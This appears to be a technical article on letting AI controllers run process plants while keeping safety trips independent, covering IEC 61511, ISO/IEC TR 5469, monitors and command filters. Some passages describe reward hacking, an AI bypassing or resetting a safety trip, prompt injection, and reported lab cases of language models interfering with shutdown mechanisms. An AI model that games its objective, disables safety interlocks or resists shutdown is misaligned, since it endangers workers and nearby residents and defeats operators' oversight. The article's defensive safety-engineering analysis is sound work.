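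Some errors come from the model's objective. A model trained to maximize production, with a penalty for downtime, may read the pressure correctly and still keep the valve open because its training gave too little weight to rare accidents. TR 5469 describes a related problem, reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on the measure it was trained on by violating its designers' assumptions.

The self-stop also relies on equipment that may have caused the fault. If PV-101 has seized open or the processor has frozen, the model can't close the valve, even if its diagnosis is correct. Under IEC 61511, a protection layer in the control system must be independent of the initiating cause, so the self-stop gets no credit as protection against the AI's own errors.

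The argument is weaker for causes outside the AI, such as a blocked gas outlet, because the model didn't create the hazard and may detect it correctly. If the company specifies, tests and controls the function as it would any other protective function in the BPCS, a risk reduction factor of up to 10 is possible in principle. However, emergencies are rare and may look unlike anything in the training data, and TR 5469 notes that it is typically not possible to verify how a model behaves on such inputs. The PFD measured in ordinary upsets may therefore be too low for an emergency.

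A second AI model could monitor the first. TR 5469 suggests ways to make redundant models fail differently, including separate teams, training data, labeling rules, sensors and hardware. But if both models read PT-101, the plugged pipe gives them the same wrong reading.

### Bypassing, resetting and retuning the safety system

An AI agent that works through the control system's screens or the engineering workstation could issue the same bypass and reset commands as the staff.

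A bypass has no visible effect on the process. A reset reopens UV-102, and if the cause of the trip is still there, the pressure climbs again. Retuning could raise the limit above the vessel's design pressure, and a proof test against the new limit wouldn't reveal this.

As with a shared transmitter, if the AI disables the trip in 10% of the demands it causes, the vessel bursts 11 times as often as the LOPA predicts. It is quite plausible that the AI would both cause a demand and disable the trip, because a model that reads 38 bar when the true pressure is 51 could classify the trip as spurious and clear it. The Bayer operators had a similar reason to bypass an interlock that seemed to be blocking a normal start-up.

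Write access also helps intruders. CISA lists prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI reads, among the risks that AI adds to a plant. If the control system in the *Cyber LOPA* example contained an AI with full authority over the safety system, an attacker who took over the control system would almost certainly get into the safety system too. The chance that an attacker controls both would rise from about 0.0023 to 0.034, roughly 15-fold.

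In some laboratory tests, language models have interfered with mechanisms meant to shut them down, although researchers dispute whether this shows anything beyond conflicting instructions and a trained tendency to finish tasks. Plant designers don't need to settle that dispute, because a bypass command does the same damage whether the AI issues it after misreading the process or to avoid being stopped.

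An AI controller that can write to the safety logic breaks the separation that IEC 61511 requires, unless something outside the AI, such as a key switch that a person has to turn, blocks harmful commands. With read-only access, an AI could still see the status of every bypass and remind staff of one they had forgotten.

### Working inside the safety system

An AI could also replace the fixed rule in USC-102. It would then be part of the SIS, and the company would have to meet all the standard's requirements for a conventional logic solver.

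A neural network would not improve the separator's shutdown, because the rule is to close UV-102 at 50 bar and the network could at best reproduce it. A learned model is more attractive where engineers can't easily write the rule down, but then they have no complete specification to test it against. TR 5469 lists the lack of an advance specification and the limits of test coverage among the main problems in verifying AI.

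Statistical testing can fill part of the gap. To show with 95% confidence that the PFD is below 0.01, a company needs about 300 representative demands in a row without a failure. A plant that has one real demand in ten years can't collect that many, so most would have to come from a simulator. The result would then depend on how well the simulator reproduces real emergencies.

Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read the software part of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, as not recommending AI for SIL 2 or above, and regard the process-industry standard as equally rigid. They call this practically a ban, but IEC 61508 allows a company to use a "not recommended" technique if it justifies the exception in writing. They think the restriction hinders energy savings and other environmental gains. But their examples for the chemical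 industry are predicting alarms that repeatedly switch on and off and diagnosing plant health. An AI can do both by advising staff, without deciding when to trip the plant.

A company can also use an AI model to find a rule without putting the model in the SIS. TR 5469 mentions that people sometimes extract knowledge from an AI model and reimplement it as ordinary software. If a model trained on separator data showed that a fast pressure rise combined with a high liquid level always precedes trouble, engineers could check the finding and program it into USC-102 as a fixed condition, which staff could then test like any other trip.

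### What an AI's stop can add

The strongest argument for letting an AI stop the process is that it might act sooner. UV-102 acts when the pressure reaches 50 bar. A model that also reads the pressure at the wells might detect a surge ten minutes earlier, when closing PV-101 partway would be enough.

Some hazards don't push any single measurement past a limit. At Bayer, the danger came from feeding a mixture with too much methomyl into a nearly empty, cold vessel. A model that combined the solvent level, temperature and laboratory results might have flagged this before the chemicals began to heat themselves. But detecting such hazards doesn't always require AI, since a simple comparison of two measurements could have exposed the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

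A controlled ramp-down also gives hot equipment more time to cool evenly than a trip does, and gives operators more time to warn other units. It may send less gas to the flare and let the process return to normal without a full restart.

Acting earlier reduces demands on the SIS. Suppose the control loop, a blocked gas outlet and a surge from the wells each cause 0.1 demands a year, or 0.3 in total. If the AI controller fails as often as the old loop but prevents half of the other demands, the total falls to 0.2 and the accident frequency falls in proportion. If it prevents as many but fails twice as often as the old loop, the total is back at 0.3.

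This benefit makes the vessel safer whether or not the LOPA credits it. But companies often buy advanced control to run closer to the limits, and a separator held at 46 bar instead of 40 reaches 50 bar sooner after any fault. An owner who uses the better control to increase production may end up with as many demands on the safety system as before.

A model could also reduce spurious trips, for example by detecting that PT-102 is drifting away from the other instruments before the drift causes a trip. Staff could then schedule the transmitter's repair. Letting the model cancel trips it classified as spurious would save more production, but the model could then also cancel a real trip.

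### A request without a veto

The company could let the AI request a trip but never prevent one, which would keep the benefits and avoid the bypass problem. USC-102 would close UV-102 if PT-102 read above 50 bar or if the AI sent a request. The AI would have no connection to the reset, the bypass or the limit. The company would not count the request as protection against errors that the AI causes.

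If the model misses a hazard, the separator is no worse protected than before, because the 50 bar trip doesn't depend on the request. This holds only if the request can't damage the trip in some other way. Designers would therefore want the request to have its own input, isolated from the PT-102 signal, as with other signals in the SIS that aren't part of a SIF. Fail-safe practice would also trip the plant if the request signal were lost, but then every restart of the AI's computer would close UV-102. Since the request isn't credited with reducing risk, designers can reasonably have its loss raise an alarm instead.

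A model can also request too many trips, and needless trips are themselves hazardous, because hot vessels cool unevenly and operators have to take the plant through another start-up. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Together, the blocked outlet and the surge burst the separator about 0.00002 times a year with the trip and the relief valve in place, so even a model that caught every such event could prevent no more than that. The table gives the number of needless trips that would cancel this benefit, for three assumed probabilities that a trip and restart lead to an equally serious accident:

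| Chance of a serious accident per trip and restart | Needless trips that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 a year |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in five years |

Trip requests are much easier to justify when no existing trip covers the hazard. If such a hazard causes 0.001 accidents a year and the AI prevents half of them, there are 0.0005 fewer accidents a year. If each restart carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of an accident, it would take 50 needless trips a year to cancel that benefit. Trip requests therefore make most sense for hazards that no fixed limit detects, and for processes that are easy to restart.

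Real emergencies are so rare that most trips requested by even an accurate model would be false alarms. If the two outside causes require a stop 0.2 times a year and the model checks the process every minute, a false-alarm rate of one in a million per check produces about 0.5 false requests a year, or roughly seven in ten of all requests. At one in 100,000, there would be about five false requests a year, or 96% of the total. CISA advises operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. It also warns that AI alarm errors distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents. Repeated needless trips could lead staff to disconnect the model's trip request, as they have done with other troublesome safeguards.

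Designers can reduce unnecessary trips by having the AI ramp the process down first and request a trip only if the danger persists, or by limiting its requests to hazards that leave a few minutes to respond. Asking an operator to confirm each request would filter out some false ones, but it takes time and the operator can be wrong. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road, can't see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. Similarly, an operator who can't see why the AI is requesting a trip when the plant looks normal could refuse a valid request.

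Staff can come to rely on the request even if the safety analysis takes no credit for it. CISA notes that people who depend too much on AI can miss safety information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skills to run equipment without it. Proof tests of the 50 bar trip would have to continue on schedule, even after years in which the AI had stopped every upset before the trip was needed.

With those limits, the best way to let an AI stop the process through the SIS is to let it request a shutdown but not block one. This doesn't protect against the AI's own errors, so the plant still needs a trip that can handle them without the AI's help.

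### Guidance and standards

In December 2025, the agencies led by CISA wrote that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reasoned that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can fabricate plausible but false information. They don't extend this to all AI, and their list of current and potential uses includes small, pre-trained predictive models in local controllers that help to maintain a known safe state.

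The agencies also recommend limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. They prefer that the plant send data out to the AI rather than give it a standing connection into the plant's network. A controller that sets PV-101 every few seconds can't work that way, so the advice suits systems that analyze data or make recommendations better than it suits an AI controller. All of the guidance is voluntary.

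TR 5469 covers three uses of AI in functional safety: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The separator with an AI controller and an ordinary trip is an example of the second use. A controller that guards against its own errors would be an example of the first if the plant relied on it for that protection.

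The report sorts each use on two scales. The usage level describes how close the AI is to the safety function, and on those definitions the roles discussed here fall roughly as follows:

| Role of the AI | Usage level | Position under IEC 61511 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a planned shutdown | C: indirect effect on safety | Control, no credit |
| Stops the process after its own errors | C if the plant doesn't rely on it, otherwise A1 | Not independent of the cause, no credit |
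| Requests a trip but can't prevent one | C | No credit against its own errors |
| Bypasses, resets or retunes the SIS | Doesn't fit C, since the effect is direct | Conflicts with the required separation unless something outside the AI blocks harmful commands |
| Decides when the SIS trips | A1: automated decisions in the safety system | All requirements for a SIS apply |
| Checks SIS equipment for faults | A2: no automated decisions | Depends on whether it can harm a SIF |
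| Helps engineers design the trip logic | B1 or B2: used only in development | Engineers verify the finished logic as usual |

There is also a Level D, for AI so well segregated that it has no effect on the safety function.

The other scale describes how well engineers can assure the technology. Class I covers AI that existing safety standards can handle, such as a simple linear formula whose parameters engineers set by hand. Class II covers AI that needs methods beyond those standards. Class III covers AI for which nobody knew of adequate methods when ISO and the IEC published the report. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. The report offers no solution for Class III AI at Levels A to C.

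Read strictly, this applies even to a neural network that only controls the process, because its errors change the demand rate. The practical solution is to assume a pessimistic failure rate for the AI and build a trip that can handle it, so that the safety case depends as little as possible on the model's performance.

As a technical report, TR 5469 sets no requirements. ISO and the IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), because existing functional safety standards "do not comprehensively address requirements for AI safety-critical systems", according to its proposal on the site of the British standards body BSI. Part 1 keeps the same three uses but provides requirements for them, according to its scope on the project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. Part 3 was still a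 committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, so its text could change before publication.

### European law and the power to stop

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Sovrano and Masetti had already found this category in the 2021 proposal. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that fulfills a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The second half of that definition could cover any AI that sets PV-101. However, a recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it and aren't necessary for it to function. On that reading, an AI that trips a gas plant is a safety component, but one that only runs the plant probably isn't.

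Refineries and chemical works aren't on that list, but their AI can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs third-party assessment. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, is more relevant to equipment such as compressors than to a whole plant. It requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially "self-evolving" behavior. It's unclear whether this covers a model whose maker freezes it before sale, although TR 5469 accepts no other kind of machine learning inside a safety function.

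Neither law specifies whether an AI may stop a process. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, asks more broadly who may stop a running system and on what evidence. He distinguishes four kinds of stop, typical of escalators, process plants, railways and systems of AI agents. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button because the hazard is visible and stopping is generally safe, though a needless stop can injure riders. A process plant must be stopped in sequence, because the wrong order creates new hazards. With AI agents, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and the system may work around the attempt.

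Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Among incidents where a stop had been possible, those involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means, whereas those involving informational or economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority. Incidents that somebody stopped early are less likely to reach a database, so the 80% probably overstates how often nobody stops the system. The result for physical harm is still a reason to build the means to stop into the plant, as an SIS does, rather than rely on a legal power to order a stop.

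Of the 40 governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, seven contain binding requirements for stopping AI. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume. On the separator, USC-102 enforces at least one condition for resuming operation, because UV-102 stays closed until a person resets it.

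## How are AI controllers combined with independent protection today?

In the cases that companies have published so far, the AI works in the control layer and other equipment can trip the process. The AI may advise operators, adjust a conventional controller's output within fixed bounds, or move the valves itself. If it moves the valves, a monitor can stand ready to replace it, or a filter can correct its commands. The separator's 50 bar trip would be the same in all these arrangements and would take no commands from the AI. The arrangements differ in how many of the AI's mistakes reach the trip.

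### An AI that only advises

An advisory model reads plant data, calculates a better set point or valve position and displays it. An operator decides whether to enter it. The model can't write to the control system, so if its computer crashes, PIC-101 keeps running as before.

The operator is the only check on the advice, and usually sees the same PT-101 reading that the model used. An experienced operator may reject an odd recommendation, but one that follows logically from a false reading will look reasonable.

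Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, uses this arrangement on a distillation process that separates 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons. Its researchers built the models from more than a million simulations. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators got a model-based dashboard in late 2024. The figure comes from the company's own researchers, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the models' effect from that of other changes, such as operators paying closer attention to steam. Evonik is now developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically, which would remove the operator's check.

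### An AI that trims a conventional controller

Suppose PIC-101 commands PV-101 to open 40%, and the AI may add or subtract up to five percentage points. A limiter, a few lines of ordinary code, enforces this limit. It doesn't need a sensor, but it should run in the control system rather than on the AI's computer, so that a bad software update to the AI can't remove it.

*AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems* (Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer, 2022) proposes this design for processes where safety matters. Nobody can test a neural network on every possible input, but in this design engineers know the limits of what the network can do and can test the plant against them. The paper is conceptual and includes no trial.

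Their argument works well for a constant error. If the AI always adds five points, the pressure creeps above 40 bar and PIC-101 lowers its own command until the pressure returns. The argument works less well in two situations. After a surge from the wells, PIC-101 may command PV-101 to close completely while the AI's correction holds it slightly open, so designers should cancel the correction when the pressure is high. The AI could also swing between plus five and minus five in time with the loop's natural oscillation, which would move the pressure much further than a constant error would. Engineers therefore have to test the timing of the corrections as well as their size.

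In another version, PIC-101 still controls the valve and the AI chooses only the set point, say between 38 and 42 bar. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, offers this option as well as ones where the AI gives advice or controls the process directly. At worst, the AI can hold the separator at 42 bar, which leaves a margin of 8 bar below the trip instead of 10. In both versions, PIC-101 also acts on any false reading from PT-101, and limiting the AI does not prevent that.

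### An AI that moves the valves

The longest-running published example is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that produces butadiene for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant when the trial began, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Waste heat from other parts of the plant drives the column, and steam makes up the shortfall. Two valves control the waste heat, and operators used to set them by hand because weather and changes in composition kept upsetting the liquid level. According to Yokogawa's slides *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), earlier attempts to automate the job with rules and with model predictive control, which plans ahead using a mathematical model of the process, had failed.

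Yokogawa trained the AI on a simulator of the column using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. According to Chai, the training took only 30 to 40 cycles. Engineers then checked the AI's choices against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. For a while, operators entered its valve positions by hand. From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the AI moved the valves itself for 840 hours, and Yokogawa (2022) reported that "basically, no human intervention was required."

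The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. When ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system, Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% lower steam use than under manual control, including the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Chai gives the same figure and now reports three years of full operation.

Yokogawa says the trial relied on the plant's existing interlocks and a plan for AI malfunctions, but that doesn't establish how independent the protection was. Yokogawa defines an interlock as a mechanism that prevents a start-up until certain conditions are met, and its control system includes interlocking functions. Bayer's interlocks were in the control system. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's interview with the plant's staff, one of them mentions separate "safety instrumentation", but nobody describes what conditions trip it or whether it shares sensors with the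 AI.

The accounts also differ on whether the model changed. In 2023 Yokogawa said the same model had stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and Chai's slides list zero model changes. According to the interview, a new version went into use in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. If the model did change, the 840 hours are evidence about an earlier version.

Even if a controller runs for 35 days without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 30 a year, at 95% confidence. Three years without a failure would lower that limit to about one a year. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1 a year, the figure LOPA commonly assumes for a conventional loop, would take about 30 years without a failure.

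Yokogawa has since installed several AI agents of the same type at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the unit that uses liquid amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Each agent trained on a simulator before controlling real equipment. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power, along with far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and the company didn't give the length of the comparison or the baseline. The agents work through Yokogawa's control system, which the company says lets them use the plant's existing safety functions, though it doesn't mention a SIS by name.

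### A monitor that hands over to a simpler controller

A monitor is a small conventional program that watches the process while the AI runs it. If the pressure gets too close to the trip limit, the monitor disconnects the AI from PV-101 and connects a simpler controller, such as PIC-101. Computer scientists call this design Simplex, and aviation engineers usually call it run-time assurance. Engineers can use it without proving the AI safe, as long as they show that the monitor switches early enough and that the simpler controller can recover from there.

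The monitor switches to the simpler controller early enough if it leaves the AI in control only when the simpler controller could still keep the pressure below the limit, whatever the AI commands before the monitor's next check.

Suppose the separator's pressure can rise by at most 3 bar a minute with PV-101 wide open. Detection and switching take 10 seconds, which costs 0.5 bar. PV-101 then needs a minute to close far enough to stop the rise, and if the rise slows steadily over that minute, it costs another 1.5 bar. With 1 bar allowed for transmitter error, the monitor has to switch at:

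50 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 1 = 47 bar

If the valve needed two minutes, the switching point would be 45.5 bar. An owner who wants to run the separator at 46 bar would then have to buy a faster valve to use this monitor. Schöning and colleagues, who describe a similar design, consider the fallback controller easy compared with choosing the settings of the switch.

A limit on one measurement isn't always enough. At Bayer, a monitor that checked only the temperature would have switched to a good controller too late to save the vessel. The switching condition would have had to include the amount of methomyl in the vessel, which was measured only by laboratory sampling.

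### Which sensor and computer the monitor uses

The cheapest monitor reads pressure transmitter PT-101 and runs on the same computer as the AI, so it stops working if that computer freezes. Moving the monitor into the control system prevents this, but a stuck PT-101 would still give both the monitor and the AI a false reading.

To estimate roughly how much a separate transmitter helps, suppose the AI causes one dangerous pressure rise a year, which is about the lowest rate that three years without incident could support, and 30% of these rises begin with a false reading from PT-101. Faults in the valve and its wiring cause another 0.1 a year, and no monitor can help with those because the fallback controller uses the same valve. The monitor fails one time in ten. The relief valve and the tolerable accident frequency are the same as before.

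| Monitor | Demands on the trip a year | Risk reduction the trip needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1,100 (SIL 3) |
| Reads PT-101 | 0.47 | 470 (SIL 2) |
| Has its own transmitter | 0.20 | 200 (SIL 2) |

In the middle row, where the transmitter is shared, the monitor reduces the AI's dangerous errors by a factor of only 2.7. This protection is real but too small to credit in LOPA, so the analyst would still have to specify a SIL 3 trip.

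The last row also depends on the fallback. Suppose PT-101 sticks at 35 bar while the monitor's own transmitter shows 47. If the monitor switches to PIC-101 as the fallback, and PIC-101 reads PT-101, then PIC-101 will open the valve further. The fallback has to either read the monitor's transmitter or move PV-101 to a fixed position that engineers know to be safe.

### Why the monitor is normally a control function

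The monitor protects against a hazard, but it isn't a safety instrumented function. One reason is that a handover is meant to keep the gas flowing under another controller, which continues to adjust the valve every second, rather than to bring the process to a safe state.

The other reason is that most plants would run the monitor on control-system hardware, and their staff would change its settings under the control system's looser procedures. The monitor can therefore be credited with a risk reduction factor of at most 10, like any other BPCS layer. To claim more, the company would have to treat the monitor, the switch and the fallback as part of a SIS.

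If the monitor fails on the separator, the pressure passes 47 bar and the trip acts at 50 bar, so the monitor only serves to avoid some trips. On a reactor that needs continuous cooling to stay safe, a failed handover causes an accident, so the handover is a safety function even if the drawings label it as something else.

### A filter on the AI's commands

A filter between the AI and the valve calculates what each command would do. It passes safe commands and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest safe command, and the AI stays in control throughout.

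For the separator, the filter could let the pressure rise more slowly the closer it gets to 48 bar:

largest allowed rise, in bar a minute = 0.5 × (48 − pressure)

At 40 bar the rule allows the pressure to rise by 4 bar a minute, which is faster than the wells can raise it, so the filter does nothing. At 45 bar it allows 1.5 bar a minute, and at 48 bar no rise. If the AI commands a wide-open valve at 45 bar, the filter reduces the opening until the expected rise is 1.5 bar a minute. Control engineers call this kind of rule a control barrier function.

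The filter needs a pressure reading and a model of how the valve position affects the pressure. The gap between 48 and 50 bar covers errors in that model. If the pressure always rises 0.5 bar a minute faster than the filter calculates, it levels off at 49 bar. With an error of 1 bar a minute, it reaches 50 bar and the plant trips. A slow valve also uses up some of this margin. If PT-101 is stuck at 35 bar, the filter allows too fast a rise and passes every command.

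Unlike a handover, a filter can face two limits that conflict. For example, the pressure may require a smaller valve opening while a compressor downstream needs a minimum flow of gas. No command then satisfies both limits, so the filter needs a fallback of its own. Staff may also not notice that the AI is getting worse, because the filter corrects its mistakes. They should log every correction and investigate if corrections become more frequent.

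Google used a simpler kind of filter, which rejects commands, when it gave an AI direct control of cooling in several data centers in 2018. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that an earlier version, which only made recommendations, had cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. Google DeepMind (2018) described eight safety mechanisms. The AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence. Software then checks the chosen action against limits set by the data center's operators, and the local control system verifies it again on site. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, according to DataCentreNews UK.

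The on-site check is more valuable than the AI's own confidence estimate because it works even if the cloud software is faulty. A cooling failure in a data center can damage servers and interrupt services, but it doesn't release toxic chemicals, so Google's experience isn't evidence about protecting people who live near a chemical works.

### What has to follow when the AI is switched off

CISA advises owners to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems. These thresholds are of little use unless another controller or a person is ready to take over PV-101 immediately.

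When a conventional controller takes over from the AI, it has to start from the valve's actual position. Suppose the AI is holding PV-101 at 30%, and PIC-101 last ran the separator with the valve at 60%. If PIC-101 resumes with its old output, the valve jumps open when the pressure is already too high. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which makes PIC-101's output follow the valve's actual position while the AI is in control.

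The control system should also treat more than a few seconds without a signal from the AI as a reason to hand over control. Otherwise, if the AI's computer crashes or the network link fails, the valve may stay where the last command put it.

People respond much more slowly than controllers. If an operator needs five minutes to notice an alarm, understand it and act, a pressure rising by 3 bar a minute gains 15 bar in that time. The AI would have to hand over at 34 bar, which is below the separator's normal pressure. With a handover at 45 bar, manual control is a workable fallback only if the pressure can't rise faster than about 0.8 bar a minute. If it can, the fallback has to be automatic, or the plant will trip.

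The state of the plant at the handover matters as much as the time. The Yokkaichi staff said that if things went wrong they could stop the AI and return to normal operation on the distributed control system (DCS), the networked type of BPCS found in most large plants. For those two valves, normal operation had meant manual control. The staff also said that a person can't operate both valves at once, and that the AI sometimes moves them in ways people would never think of. An operator who takes over may therefore find the column in an unfamiliar condition, and after three years of AI control will have little recent practice. During the 35-day trial, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI. Yokogawa hasn't published whether any of them did or, if so, how the column behaved.

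Regular practice handovers would help with this by keeping operators' skills up and revealing hidden faults in the switch, which otherwise sits idle like a shutdown valve. An operator should also decide when the AI gets control back. If control returned automatically as soon as the pressure dropped below 47 bar, it could switch between the two controllers every few minutes.

### AI agents for control systems

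Since 2025 the big suppliers have been adding AI agents, most of them advisory, to their control systems. Honeywell, a US supplier, says its assistant predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead on average in pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies (IoT M2M Council, *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant*). Operators get this time in addition to whatever the alarm itself allows, but its value depends on how many false predictions come with the correct ones.

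Emerson (2026), another US supplier, announced five agents for power and water plants in July and planned to launch them in the fall, with 28 more to follow. They act only with human approval. One explains why an automatic start-up sequence has stalled, and Emerson says it found an unmet start condition in seconds where staff would have needed hours. This could improve safety. At Bayer, an agent that traced the blocked start-ups to the weak heater might have led staff to repair it. But an agent that suggested overriding the start condition would reduce safety, and a tired operator might approve the override.

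Honeywell manager Colin Hams previewed the company's next product, Experion Cognition, in June (Control Global, *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release*, 2026). The AI runs in its own software layer, normally on separate hardware, so that engineers can update it without touching the control system. The plant's own experts check each situation and response before the product offers it to operators, so the AI doesn't invent responses while the plant is running.

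This product can also act without waiting for an operator. In Hams's example, the software replaces a drifted sensor's reading with a calculated value. On the separator, this could keep PIC-101 working when PT-101 sticks, the fault considered in all the arrangements above. But if the software wrongly judges a healthy transmitter to be faulty, it feeds the controller a false pressure and causes a demand on the trip. The calculated value must therefore never reach USC-102. The calculation shouldn't rely on PT-102 either, or the controller and the trip would again share a transmitter.

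Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are also developing agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while people keep control of critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. Whether such an agent needs a monitor or a filter depends on which actions it can initiate, so a buyer should first ask for a list of those actions.

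### Who reports the results

Almost all the published results come from a company that sells or uses the AI:

| Case | What the AI does | Who reports it | Safety system | Trips and handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | Moves two valves | Yokogawa and the plant's owner | Existing interlocks kept; no change to a SIS reported | No count |
| Fadhili gas plant | Controls acid gas removal | Yokogawa and Aramco | Existing safety functions kept; SIS not named | No count |
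| Google data centers | Controls cooling equipment | Google | Local control system checks commands; no SIS described | No count |
| Evonik distillation | Advises operators | Evonik's researchers | No change reported | No count |
| Honeywell pilots | Predicts alarms and flags faults | Honeywell | Honeywell says it keeps every critical safeguard | Some trips avoided at TotalEnergies; no count |

The steam and energy savings are plausible, and companies have good reasons to measure them carefully, but savings don't measure safety. To show how the AI affects safety, a plant would need to publish how often its SIS tripped in the years before and after the AI took over, how often a monitor or operator disconnected the AI, and what the process was doing each time. Plants already record trips, so the trip rates should be easy to produce.

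An experiment by the Swedish research institute RISE is a rare result from outside the suppliers, although RISE works with industrial companies and suppliers on the project. Its researchers had AI agents monitor a simulated timber dryer, diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. When the researchers made a humidity sensor drift gradually, none of the AI models they tested identified the fault, and no alarm sounded even though the simulated wood was spoiling, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* ("No AI agent detected the faulty sensor").

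A simulated timber dryer is very different from a gas plant, and Honeywell's agent is built specifically to handle faulty sensors, so it may do better than the agents in the RISE test. But the limits on the agents' actions didn't help in that test, because the damage came from a fault the agents had missed. A second humidity sensor with a simple alarm, wired to neither the agents nor their computer, would probably have detected the fault.

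## How can independence be verified?

An owner who lets an AI control the separator needs evidence that the 50 bar trip will still work when the AI goes wrong. A drawing with two transmitters and two valves is weak evidence, because Buncefield's gauge and switch were also separate instruments and both failed. Engineers have several established ways to look for hidden connections between the control system and the trip, but each can miss some.

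### Listing what the two systems share

Dependent-failure analysis starts with a list of everything the control and safety systems have in common. For the separator, the list includes pipe connections, power supplies, compressed air, cabinets and network switches. It should also include things that drawings leave out, such as the engineering workstation, the technicians, their test gauges, the maintenance contractor and the hazard study behind both designs. For each item, the analysts ask what single event could both raise the pressure and disable the trip. They then remove the shared item, find a way to detect its failure, or estimate how often it will fail. They may also search the plant room by room for equipment that one fire or burst pipe could reach.

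The list depends on what its writers know. At Hatch, the engineer who updated the software didn't know that a restart would affect the control system.

A fault tree turns the list into a calculation. Engineers look for its minimal cut sets, the combinations of failures that cause the accident only if every one of them happens. The separator bursts only if the pressure rises, the trip fails and the relief valve fails, so with nothing shared, every minimal cut set contains at least three failures. A shorter one points to a shared part:

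| Arrangement | Shortest cut set | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Separate connections to the vessel | PV-101 sticks open, UV-102 sticks open, relief valve stays shut | 3 |
| PT-101 and PT-102 on one connection | Connection plugs, relief valve stays shut | 2 |
| Relief valve on that connection too | Connection plugs | 1 |

The plug in the middle row affects both systems because it causes the pressure rise and also keeps the trip from detecting it. If the connection plugs once in 300 years, this cut set alone leads to about 0.00003 vessel bursts a year, three times the tolerable frequency.

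Software can find the cut sets in a large fault tree, but only among the failures the analyst included. If the analyst works from one drawing of the control loop and another of the trip, the tree may show two connections where the plant has one, so somebody has to compare the tree with the actual pipework. A trip limit set too high or a missing padlock appears in the tree only if the analyst thought of it.

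### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault in one system and check whether the other still works. With the separator shut down, or on a test rig with the same hardware, they could freeze PIC-101's processor, cut its power, flood its network with traffic and restart every connected computer. Each time, they would feed PT-102 a false pressure of 50 bar and check whether UV-102 closes. If an AI controls the process, they would also have it command PV-101 to open fully during the test. A trial restart on a copy of the Hatch system might well have exposed the reset.

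This method finds only the faults that engineers think of and can safely cause. It won't reveal a slow process, such as one corrosive fluid attacking both valves, and tests on a rig will miss an extra cable that somebody later installs at the plant.

Proof tests check the real equipment, but usually one function at a time while everything else is working. The separator's trip and relief valve could both pass every year and still fail together. The same test can reveal more if the plant sometimes runs it with the control system switched off or sending wrong commands.

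### Assessment by people outside the project

IEC 61511 also requires a functional safety assessment, in which a team judges whether the work done so far is good enough to achieve the required safety. The guidance in Part 2 of the 2003 edition, published by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), distinguishes this from an audit. Auditors check records to see whether competent people followed the procedures as often as required, but they don't have to judge whether the procedures were adequate. At Buncefield, an auditor could have confirmed that technicians tested the level switch on schedule, but an assessor would have had to ask whether the test left the switch working.

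At least one assessment has to take place before the hazard is present, and some companies add one before construction, when mistakes are cheaper to fix. The assessment team needs a senior person from outside the project, because outsiders are more objective and a project manager is less likely to ignore a senior colleague. A company can use its own staff as assessors if they have separate management and resources.

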